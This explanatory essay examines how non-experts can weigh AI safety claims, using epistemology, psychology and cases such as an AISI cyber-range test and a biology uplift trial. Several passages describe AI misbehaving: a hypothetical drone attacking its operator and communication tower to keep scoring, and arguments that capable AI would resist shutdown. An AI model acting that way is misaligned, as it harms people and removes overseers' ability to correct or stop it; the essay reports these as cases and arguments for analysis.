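# How non-experts can judge AI safety claims they cannot check themselves

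## What is epistemic vigilance, and why do AI safety claims call for it?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental and social processes people use to guard against misinformation. People learn much of what they know from others, who can be mistaken or can lie. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) used the term to bring together work on this problem from philosophy, linguistics and psychology. An AI safety claim is any statement, whether a warning or a reassurance, about how dangerous or safe an AI system or its development is. These claims are a hard case for epistemic vigilance because hardly anyone who hears one can test it.

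A claim from December 2026 gives an idea of what testing would involve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The network, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a set of simulated machines on which testers can watch how far an attacker gets. Its builders did not deliberately include a way in. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and no active defenders on the network, and it disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access.

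To check this result, someone who doubted it would need the models with the safeguards off, which OpenAI does not offer to the public. They would also need a network comparable to Zero Energy, which experts spent five months building, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. And they would need enough training in computer security to read the full records of the runs and judge whether a model had found a real weakness or had merely profited from a mistake in the set-up. Computing power would be the smallest obstacle. Faisal put the fastest run at about $50, though that covers only the use of a model that someone else has already trained at far greater expense. Outsiders know about the set-up error because AISI chose to mention it.

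A non-expert is anyone who lacks the training, data or access needed to test a particular claim, so most computer scientists are non-experts about Zero Energy.

### Depending on other people's knowledge

The philosopher John Hardwig named this situation in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). The paper begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

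Hardwig argued that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still rationally believe it if an expert has evidence for it and the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson might know, for example, that the expert has carried out the inquiry the claim requires. On Hardwig's account, the belief is rational even if the layperson has not done that inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. Otherwise, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

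B's reasons, however, are about A, and Hardwig denied that they are evidence for p. In his view, the case for p is no stronger after B finds out about A than it was before. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees with Hardwig that experts depend on one another but counts such reasons as evidence. Ordinary usage seems to favour Almassi, since a patient would surely count a doctor's diagnosis as some evidence of disease. On either view, Hardwig is right that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. Otherwise the belief is unsupported, even if everyone in the chain is sincere.

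Experts depend on others too, even within their own field. Hardwig's example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups then measured some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. AISI also depends on others, though to a lesser degree. It designed its ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and relies on OpenAI for the models.

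Hardwig concluded from this that a rational layperson will usually defer to experts, because a layperson may raise objections but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good ones. He made an exception for cases where the layperson has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He also conceded that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or settle the matter on some nonrational basis. Experts on AI risk do disagree, and many of them work for companies with a stake in the answer, so these exceptions often apply to AI safety claims.

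### Four kinds of AI safety claim

Hardwig also limited his argument to propositions for which evidence exists, and he took an expert's opinion to be better than a layperson's where sustained inquiry can help settle the question. Some AI safety claims meet that condition much better than others.

A reported test result, such as the one about Zero Energy, meets this condition best, because people with access to the model and the skill to run a comparable test can check it. AISI has done research on more than 30 frontier systems, the most advanced of their time, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran its own challenges on one of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class. Checking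 a result does not settle what it implies for the world outside the test. AISI noted in an earlier account of its test ranges that they lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. Before releasing Astra, it wrote that it could not rule that level out. That statement reflects the limits of OpenAI's own preliminary tests, and it is harder for an outsider to check than a score.

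Testing can disprove a claim that a safeguard works but cannot prove it. If testers with access to the safeguard get through, the claim is false. If they fail, they have learned only that these attackers failed with these methods in the time they had. The Zero Energy result is not evidence either way, because AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards engaged. Separate tests of safeguards do exist, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists safeguard assessments as part of AISI's work on an earlier OpenAI model.

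Nobody can yet check whether a forecast of future risk is right, for instance that AI-run attacks will black out a large city before 2030, though people can examine the data and assumptions behind it. If the forecaster gave a probability, even the eventual outcome may not show whether that probability was a good one.

The remaining kind is an argument about what advanced AI would do. One well-known example is that a system far more capable than people would resist attempts to switch it off, because it could pursue hardly any goal once it was off. Waiting will not settle this argument unless someone builds such a system. Critics can look for a false premise or a faulty inference, and researchers can experiment on current models, but those experiments bear on the conclusion only by analogy.

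For the Zero Energy result, Hardwig's chain of authority ends with people who watched the runs, whereas for a forecast or an argument about future systems it ends with someone's judgement, possibly a very well-informed one, about things nobody has observed. The case for simply deferring to such forecasts and arguments is therefore weaker, and a listener has more need of a way to decide how much to trust them.

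### Vigilance towards the source and towards the content

Sperber and colleagues start from the premise that a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener. The speaker does best by choosing the message most likely to produce that effect, whether or not it is true. Often the two aims coincide, as when parents teach their children or people coordinate a shared task. In many other exchanges they differ. A company that describes its product as safe hopes to sell it, and a campaigner who describes the same product as dangerous hopes for support. Both may be truthful, but a listener who believed everything would have no protection when one of them was not.

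Yet people go on talking and listening, and Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. They propose that the capacity for vigilance evolved alongside the capacity to communicate, though they present this as an outline for research and do not argue each part in detail. That average includes a great deal of everyday talk, where mistakes often come to light quickly, so it does not guarantee that vigilance works well for claims about AI.

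People can direct vigilance at the source, to decide whom to believe. In their 2010 account, Sperber and colleagues say that a reliable informant must be competent, which means having the knowledge, and benevolent, which means intending to share it truthfully with this audience. Both can vary with the topic, audience and circumstances. They give the example of a woman whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Similarly, a laboratory's engineers may know more than anyone about how their model behaves and still be less trustworthy on whether it is ready for sale. Adjusting trust to each case takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as participants with unlimited time did.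 This result does not show that the judgements were accurate. Even trained people find it hard to spot lies from a speaker's manner.

People can also be vigilant about the content of a claim. They can accept a logical proof or dismiss a flat contradiction whoever states it, but few statements are like this. They compare any other statement with the small part of their existing beliefs that comes to mind as they work out what it means. For example, a reader who thinks that chatbots cannot carry out a long task unaided might come across the Zero Energy result. If the reader thinks little of AISI, it is easiest to dismiss the report. If the reader trusts AISI and held the old belief loosely, they revise the belief. If the trust and the belief are both firm, the reader has to think about which to revise. People therefore find it hard to judge content and source separately in practice, because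 a surprising claim makes them trust its source less, and trusting the source makes them more willing to believe the claim.

On this account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, but it is not distrust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people pass within inches of strangers without anxiety because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else, ready to pay more attention if somebody starts to lurch. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) discusses how far people should trust what AI systems tell them, and borrows a distinction from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how readily they accept claims in general. Someone who resolves to be more sceptical changes only their criterion, so they reject more true claims as well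 as more false ones.

### Do people believe first and check afterwards?

Researchers disagree about how much of this checking happens unprompted. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues compared two views, which they drew from Descartes and Spinoza. In the first, people understand a statement before they accept or reject it. In the second, understanding a statement already means accepting it, and rejecting it is an extra step that takes time and effort. The two views predict different effects of distraction. If Spinoza was right, distracting people should leave them believing false statements but not affect how they judge true ones.

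Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, told 35 students they would learn words of the Hopi language. The students read sentences with invented words on a screen, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and the word "true" or "false" followed most of them. On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. In a test at the end, the students correctly identified 55% of the true statements without an interruption and 58% with one. For false statements, interruptions lowered the figure from 55% to 35%. Spinoza's view predicts this asymmetry, but the evidence is limited because each student saw only two false statements with an interruption.

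Sperber and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that people have no reason to care whether a twyrin is a doctor, because nothing follows if it isn't. Learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false, however, suggests a lot about Patrick. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment in 2005 with statements that would be informative if false, the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also argue that if people trust by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it, they must already be monitoring for those circumstances.

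Later work has narrowed Gilbert's finding further but has not refuted it. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* says people quickly recognise "soft soap is edible" as false even when distracted, because they know about soap, and reports a suspicion that the original results partly reflect a habit of guessing "true" when unsure. People seem to do some checking even when they are attending to something else. In an experiment described in *More than true or false*, readers had only to say whether the last word of a sentence was spelled correctly, and they took longer to answer "yes" when the sentence was false. By contrast, in the three preregistered experiments of *Illusory implications*, participants who had merely come across a statement, for example that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, later changed their ratings of other claims that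 followed from it, such as that the race went on during the world wars. The ratings moved up or down depending on what the first statement implied, which familiarity alone would not explain and which fits Gilbert's account better.

Together, the experiments suggest that people check statements that touch on something they know or care about, and are more likely to accept other statements unchecked. This is a problem for AI safety claims because, to a reader with no background in the subject, a test score seen in a news feed is not so different from a sentence about twyrins.

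### A novice and two experts

Even an attentive listener may not know what to do when experts disagree, a problem Hardwig left open. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treated it as a problem of its own. A novice faces two people who both claim expertise and who contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust those opinions enough to judge the two people by them. The novice therefore cannot judge them by whether they get familiar questions right, which is partly how a scientist judges a colleague. The problem is whether the novice can still have good grounds for believing one over the other.

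Goldman thought so, at least sometimes. He compared the novice to a juror with two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Likewise a novice may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have other reasons for thinking that this expert's case is better than the rival's. Hardwig's formula leaves room for reasons of that sort; what he did not do was say where someone confronted with a split should look for them. Goldman named five places:

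- The arguments that each expert offers, both for their own view and against the other's, can help the novice, who may at least notice when one side keeps failing to answer objections.
- Other experts may agree with one side or the other, and the novice can ask how many do.
- People qualified to assess the two experts may have rated their expertise, and degrees and professional credentials are a standing form of such ratings.
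- Each expert may have interests or biases that bear on the question.
- Each expert has a track record, which the novice can sometimes inspect because claims that were beyond any layperson's judgement when the expert made them have since become easy to check.

Goldman did not claim that the list was complete. His set-up also assumes experts who hold a substantial body of true beliefs about the main questions of a field and can use it to answer new ones. AI safety may not always have experts in this strong sense. Goldman also allowed a weaker sense, in which an expert merely knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. There are plainly experts in the strong sense on how attackers get into a company network. But when two people disagree in front of a novice about what systems far beyond today's would do, both may be experts only in the weak sense.

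## What can a non-expert check in the claim itself?

Goldman's list starts with the arguments that experts offer, which a novice can examine, up to a point, without knowing anything about the experts. The simplest method is coherence checking, which means checking whether a claim is consistent with itself, with its stated evidence and with what one already believes.

### How a conflict comes to light

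Sperber and colleagues argue that checking a statement for coherence takes little effort, because the few beliefs that come to mind as people work out what it means also serve to test it. Listeners work out why the statement matters by combining it with those beliefs and drawing conclusions, one of which may clash with something else they believe. In their example, someone who thinks Gil is a doctor hears from Lucy that he is only 22. These conflict only because the listener also believes that it takes many years to become a doctor. The listener is surer of that than of Gil's job or Lucy's word, and so has to either stop believing that Gil is a doctor or reject what Lucy said.

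Suppose a reader believes that an AI company tests its models thoroughly and that thorough tests take weeks. If a newspaper then reports that the company released a model two days after it finished training it, the reader will either think less of the company's testing or doubt the newspaper. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that makes their beliefs coherent again, which is not always the right change. A reader who has admired the company for years will find it easier to doubt a newspaper they barely know, even if the newspaper is correct.

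A speaker who expects disbelief can remind the listener of a fact that supports the claim. Sperber and colleagues imagine Andy remarking that his friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and Barbara replying that Steve has been visiting New York a lot, implying that he may have one there. Andy doesn't have to take Barbara's word for this, since he may have noticed the visits himself and can see what they suggest. The main reason to ask a speaker for arguments is that they let listeners use their own knowledge. But Barbara chose which fact to mention. Sperber and colleagues cite a lot of evidence that people look mainly for reasons that favour their own side, so a listener who hears only one side's case will often find it coherent.

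### Which parts of an argument are open to a novice?

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and a novice cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to check them. An esoteric statement can be written in plain English. Anyone can understand "the model found a flaw that nobody knew about", but few people can tell whether it is true. How strongly evidence supports a conclusion is often esoteric too.

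Arguments about AI risk usually mix exoteric premises, which a novice can assess, with esoteric ones, which a novice cannot. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has set out ten such arguments premise by premise, with counterarguments. The premise of one is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities and coordination, and its conclusion is that AI systems with still greater abilities would dominate humans. A novice can think about that premise, and about the reply that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to have dominated them. Whether AI systems will acquire such abilities is a largely esoteric question. A novice can therefore reject the argument if an exoteric premise is false, but cannot accept it just because all the exoteric premises are true. Rejecting the argument also does not show that its conclusion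 is false, since a better argument may support the same conclusion.

Goldman says a listener has direct justification for believing an argument's conclusion when they have good grounds for believing its premises, see that the premises support the conclusion, and believe it for that reason. Novices usually can't have this when the premises are esoteric. He thinks they may still have indirect justification, based on how well each expert argues. Suppose Ada has a rebuttal whenever Ben offers evidence, and Ben never manages to rebut hers. A novice can't tell whether Ada's rebuttals are correct, but her knowing more than Ben about the subject would explain why she always has one, and would make her conclusion more likely to be right.

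Ada may just be the better debater. Goldman says he does not mean debating skill, and he treats quick, smooth answers as a much weaker sign than having an answer at all, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can acquire polish without expertise. He credits the legal scholar Scott Brewer with the point that a speaker's manner is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as in adversarial legal systems. This only partly answers the objection, because a novice can still mistake a confident change of subject for a real rebuttal, and a real expert may lose on Goldman's measure by admitting that an objection has no answer yet. The measure is probably most useful for written exchanges, where both sides have time to reply and the novice has time to see whether a reply addresses the objection.

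*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, criticises forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon. A commenter objected that the post dismisses the models behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, for lacking academic support, but cites only two blog posts against them. The author conceded that those criticisms were not an academic consensus either, but replied that any new model deserves scepticism until other researchers adopt it. A reader who knows nothing about forecasting can see that the objection was fair and that the author answered only part of it.

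### A worked example: do language models help novices in the laboratory?

The same post warns against using evidence of one thing as evidence of another, which it calls "evidence mismatch". A non-expert can look for this even in a technical paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. The worry is that a person who wants to make a dangerous virus could use a chatbot to make up for skills they lack.

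Seventy-seven people were randomly assigned to have access to LLMs and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. They worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

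| What a reader can find in the paper | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|
| The models were those that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered between June and August 2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests. | Whether the participants got as much out of the models as a determined and practised user would have |
| There were 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. | Whether the staff who judged the samples really did not know which group each came from |
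| The main outcome was completing three laboratory tasks, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. | Whether these tasks are a fair model of the work of making a dangerous virus |
| The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. | Whether the cell counts, DNA sequencing and statistical models were sound |

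Checking the left-hand column mostly takes patience. A reader can also check the paper's arithmetic. Four out of 77 is 5.2%, five out of 76 is 6.6%, and dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.79. After the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus to a fifth of its original level. They explain that participants had received too little DNA for the original target. A non-expert can find this change and the stated reason in the paper, but judging whether the new threshold was right takes specialist knowledge.

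Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, which means only that chance could easily have produced a gap like the one they observed. A summary saying that AI gives novices no help would therefore go beyond the result. The confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true ratios between the groups' success rates that fit the data reasonably well. Within that range, access to LLMs could do anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half, which would raise a rate of 6.6% to about 17%. Nine successes in total were too few to distinguish these possibilities. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

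Other results in the paper suggest that LLMs helped somewhat. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with LLMs. But the researchers added that analysis afterwards, and its range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

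It would be an evidence mismatch to conclude from the trial that later models are either safe or dangerous. Most of the work used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, and AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra came more than a year later. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that the most advanced models could do, partly because people will get better at using the models.

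*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month as the trial, reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. This result and the trial's can both be true, because these novices were answering questions and writing code at a computer, which is different from keeping cells alive in a dish. However, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high, not 4.16. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers relative to wrong ones, and a reader can find this out with a calculator and no knowledge of biology.

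### Can lay people tell a strong argument from a weak one?

Even young children find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. Some of the clearest evidence for adults comes from *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014), in which 42 students in Paris attempted short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. In the 35 cases where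 students had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one, none changed their minds.

Trouche and colleagues tested whether good arguments persuade people merely because they sound better. They used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married, but most people say there is no way to tell. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 switched after reading an argument for the right one. The researchers then asked other people whether a married person was looking at another married person. There is no way to tell in this case, so the same argument was no longer valid, and it persuaded only one of 26 people. In another experiment, students discussed the original puzzle in small groups. All 11 groups in the analysis that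 included someone who had already solved it adopted the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had started with a wrong one.

These results are encouraging for direct justification, but the participants had every premise in front of them and needed no specialist concepts. Trouche and colleagues describe an older experiment in which discussing a physics problem made children's answers worse. They suggest that the children lacked a concept the problem depended on, the difference between standard and angular speed. A reader who does not know how companies train AI models similarly lacks concepts needed to judge many AI safety claims. Even with the simple puzzles, a single good argument failed more often than it succeeded. Discussion seems to help. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier report that a counterintuitive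 right answer spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only see one another's answers.

The evidence on AI risk arguments is much weaker. AI Impacts tested its list of arguments on the American public in four rounds of polling, which its post *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes as small and scrappy, with very confusing results. In the largest round, which left out the counterarguments, people raised their estimates of the risk slightly more often than they lowered them. An argument about AI and music, apparently included because it was weak, did about as well as the others, and AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. But a reader of the post suggested that, if the poll simply asked how compelling the argument was, people might have found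 it a good argument that AI will contribute to music, without thinking that it had anything to do with human extinction.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. Describing AI systems in human terms made little difference compared with plainer versions of the same texts, but a set of articles warning of catastrophe changed readers' views substantially in one sitting. It is mildly reassuring that the human terms mattered so little. However, the study did not include a badly argued warning, so we don't know whether its readers would have resisted one.

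*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who came to hear Soares argue at Harvard that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies continue largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have changed their estimates most because they had just heard a good argument for the first time, or because they could not think of the objections, and the survey results fit both explanations. The survey also had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker.

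A better test would give people strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion and hide who wrote them, though authorship is hard to hide. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) compared essays on AI risk with an unrelated essay and removed all identifying marks, but about 10% of readers were still pretty sure who had written theirs. Experts also don't necessarily know the arguments already. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The argument that a very capable system would resist being switched off depends on this idea, and many AI researchers may therefore be new to that argument.

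### When coherence is a poor guide

Coherence checking is useful only if false claims fail it more often than true ones. A claim about something unprecedented conflicts with ordinary experience whether or not it is true, so the conflict is hardly evidence against it. In 2021, it would have sounded far-fetched to say that an AI system would be good enough by 2025 to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in 2025, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted, as Kestin and Soares point out. Someone who had rejected the claim because it clashed with everything they had seen computers do would have been wrong, despite reasoning in the usual way.

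Whether a claim about AI seems extraordinary depends on which experience a person compares it with. Humans dominate less capable species, which makes the danger from AI sound natural. But people also keep control of software that is far better than they are at its particular job, which makes the danger sound odd. AI Impacts lists the software example among its counterarguments. The reassuring claim that people will keep control of systems more capable than themselves at nearly everything is just as unprecedented as the warning. This weakens the objection in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* that existential risk from AI is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, because the reassuring claim would need the same kind of evidence.

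The post is more convincing when it says that a story is not evidence. A detailed scenario, hopeful or frightening, is less likely to come true as told than a bare prediction, because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. It can still seem more coherent, because each event leads naturally to the next.

Familiarity also affects which warnings people take seriously. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public engagement with AI governance, tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern rises when a message is about harms close to everyday life, such as lost jobs and mental health problems, and that talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation. These findings are useful to campaigners, but they do not show that the familiar harms are more likely or more serious.

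A false claim can fit everything a person knows. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, it was reasonable to expect LLMs to help novices a great deal, since the best models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests. In a companion study, subject specialists and forecasters with excellent records predicted that 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. That would have been about 21 people in the LLM group, but only four completed them. Hong and colleagues also found that between the second and eighth weeks, members of the internet group, who had no LLM, became more convinced that one would have helped them, while members of the LLM group became less convinced that theirs did.

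## Where did the claim come from, and how many independent sources support it?

When a false claim fits everything you know, you can find a reason to doubt it only by looking at where it came from. Source monitoring means keeping track of who made a claim, how they know it and how it reached you. This depends partly on memory, and people tend to overestimate how well they remember these details.

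### Remembering the message and losing the source

In *Source Monitoring* (1993), the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that memories do not usually carry a label naming their source. People infer the source as they remember, from what the memory is like. If it is full of sights and sounds, they conclude that they witnessed the event, and if they mainly recall the effort of thinking, they conclude that they imagined it or worked it out. They usually do this quickly and without noticing, but occasionally they reason more slowly, as when someone realises that a friend can't have told them a piece of news because the friend was abroad that week. Both kinds of judgement can go wrong. Someone who remembers that an AI system tried to stop engineers switching it off may have read this in a laboratory's test report, a novel or a post about an imagined test,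 and after a few months, memories of all three may feel much the same.

A claim from a poor source can mislead more people later than it does at first. In an experiment published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on disputed questions, such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. Some students read that the author was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that the article came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, articles from trusted sources changed more minds. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, because the trusted articles had lost some of their influence and the distrusted ones had gained some. Psychologists call this gain the sleeper effect. In a follow-up by Kelman and Hovland, the difference returned when people were reminded who the speaker was, so they had stopped connecting the message with the speaker rather than forgetting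 the speaker entirely.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and some proposed giving up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the experiments in 2004 and found that it does occur, mainly when the message is persuasive in itself and doubts about its source are strong enough to keep people from being persuaded at first. The effect was also stronger when people learned about the source after reading the message. News feeds often use that order, with a striking headline first and the claim's origin several paragraphs down, if it appears at all.

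### How a claim changes on the way

People notice a shared source when it is in front of them. If two friends tell the same story over dinner and one mentions that she heard it from the other, everyone at the table understands that there is only one source. But when people hear the story from a newspaper, a podcast and a colleague, nothing shows them that all three got it from the same place. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people are vigilant mainly about what they hear face to face, and that this vigilance is "short-sighted" about information spreading through a large population. They offer this as a hypothesis, alongside other researchers' proposal that people have an evolved bias towards adopting whatever the majority around them believes. Under either explanation, a belief can become common even if few people had their own reason to hold it. Some claims circulate with no identifiable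 source, and people accept them because many others do.

Sperber and colleagues also point out that confidence in a claim should fall as more people pass it on, even if each had good reasons to trust the person before. For example, if each retelling has a 90% chance of keeping the claim accurate, the chance that it is still accurate after five retellings is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the original speaker had only an 80% chance of being right, that falls to about 47%.

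This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but neither is true of real retellings. Some stories are harder to garble than others. If half of all stories always survive a retelling and the other half survive 80% of the time, the average survival rate per retelling is still 90%, but about 66% of stories get through five retellings intact. A journalist who goes back to the original document also removes the errors that built up in between. But people who retell a story tend to drop the same things, the dull qualifications that often made it accurate.

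A 2023 story about an AI-controlled drone was already wrong before most people repeated it. That May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to a summary on the society's website, he described a simulated test in which the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. The drone "killed" the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it.

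In early June, news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a US military simulation. The reports mostly kept the word "simulation", so they repeated the summary accurately. An Air Force spokesperson then told the news site Insider that the Air Force had run no such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said that nobody had run the experiment, and that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

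Dozens of outlets had carried the story, but together they counted as only one source, so comparing them would not have exposed the mistake. Asking how Hamilton knew would have helped more, because the summary did not say who had run the test, when, or on what system. The correction also changed the claim from a test result, which would have been evidence of how a particular system behaved, to a thought experiment, which is an argument. The argument is no weaker for the correction, because it never depended on a test. But a reader who remembers the drone and has forgotten the correction will think the argument rests on an observation.

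### What does a second expert add?

Many experts who agree on a claim may amount to one source, just as many people repeating it can. Goldman asks whether a novice should side with the expert whom more of the other experts agree with. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. A thousand such followers still give a novice no more reason to believe the guru than the guru's word alone.

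He shows this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not affect how likely the claim is. Here the evidence is that an expert believes the claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI safeguard has a serious flaw, and an expert, Xavier, says it does. If Xavier would say so 60% of the time when there was a flaw and 20% of the time when there was none, the ratio is 3. The reader converts the 10% to odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies the first number by 3, which gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

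Now a second expert, Yasmin, agrees with Xavier. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio too, but the reader has to work it out taking Xavier's opinion as given:

*chance that Yasmin agrees, given that Xavier believes the claim and it is true ÷ chance that Yasmin agrees, given that Xavier believes the claim and it is false*

If Yasmin tested the safeguard herself and her ratio is also 3, the odds become 9 to 9, and the reader should now think a flaw is as likely as not. If Yasmin believes whatever Xavier believes, she would agree with him whether or not he was right, so both chances are 100%, the ratio is 1, and the reader stays at 25%.

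Goldman notes that Yasmin's agreement can add nothing even if she is not a blind follower. She might side with Xavier only 80% or 40% of the time when he is right, but her agreement is still no evidence if she is equally likely to side with him when he is wrong. Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't prove independence. A source is independent to the degree that it would have withheld its agreement if the claim were false, whatever the other sources said. Many real cases fall between full dependence and full independence. Perhaps Yasmin read Xavier's report critically and would agree 90% of the time if he was right and 60% if he was wrong. Her agreement is then 1.5 times as likely if he is right, which raises the reader's confidence in the claim from 25% to about 33%.

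Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can deserve extra weight. The second expert may reach the conclusion independently of the first, as separate eyewitnesses or experiments do, or may start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and find that they fail. He thinks novices can often presume some independence among scientists, because scientists habitually criticise each other. But he denies that the larger group always deserves more trust. Suppose three independent experts support a claim, a guru and a hundred followers who only repeat the guru's view reject it, and each independent opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 3. The three experts multiply the odds by 27 and the guru's side divides them by 3, so a reader who began at 10% ends at 50%, even though 101 people reject the claim and only three support it.

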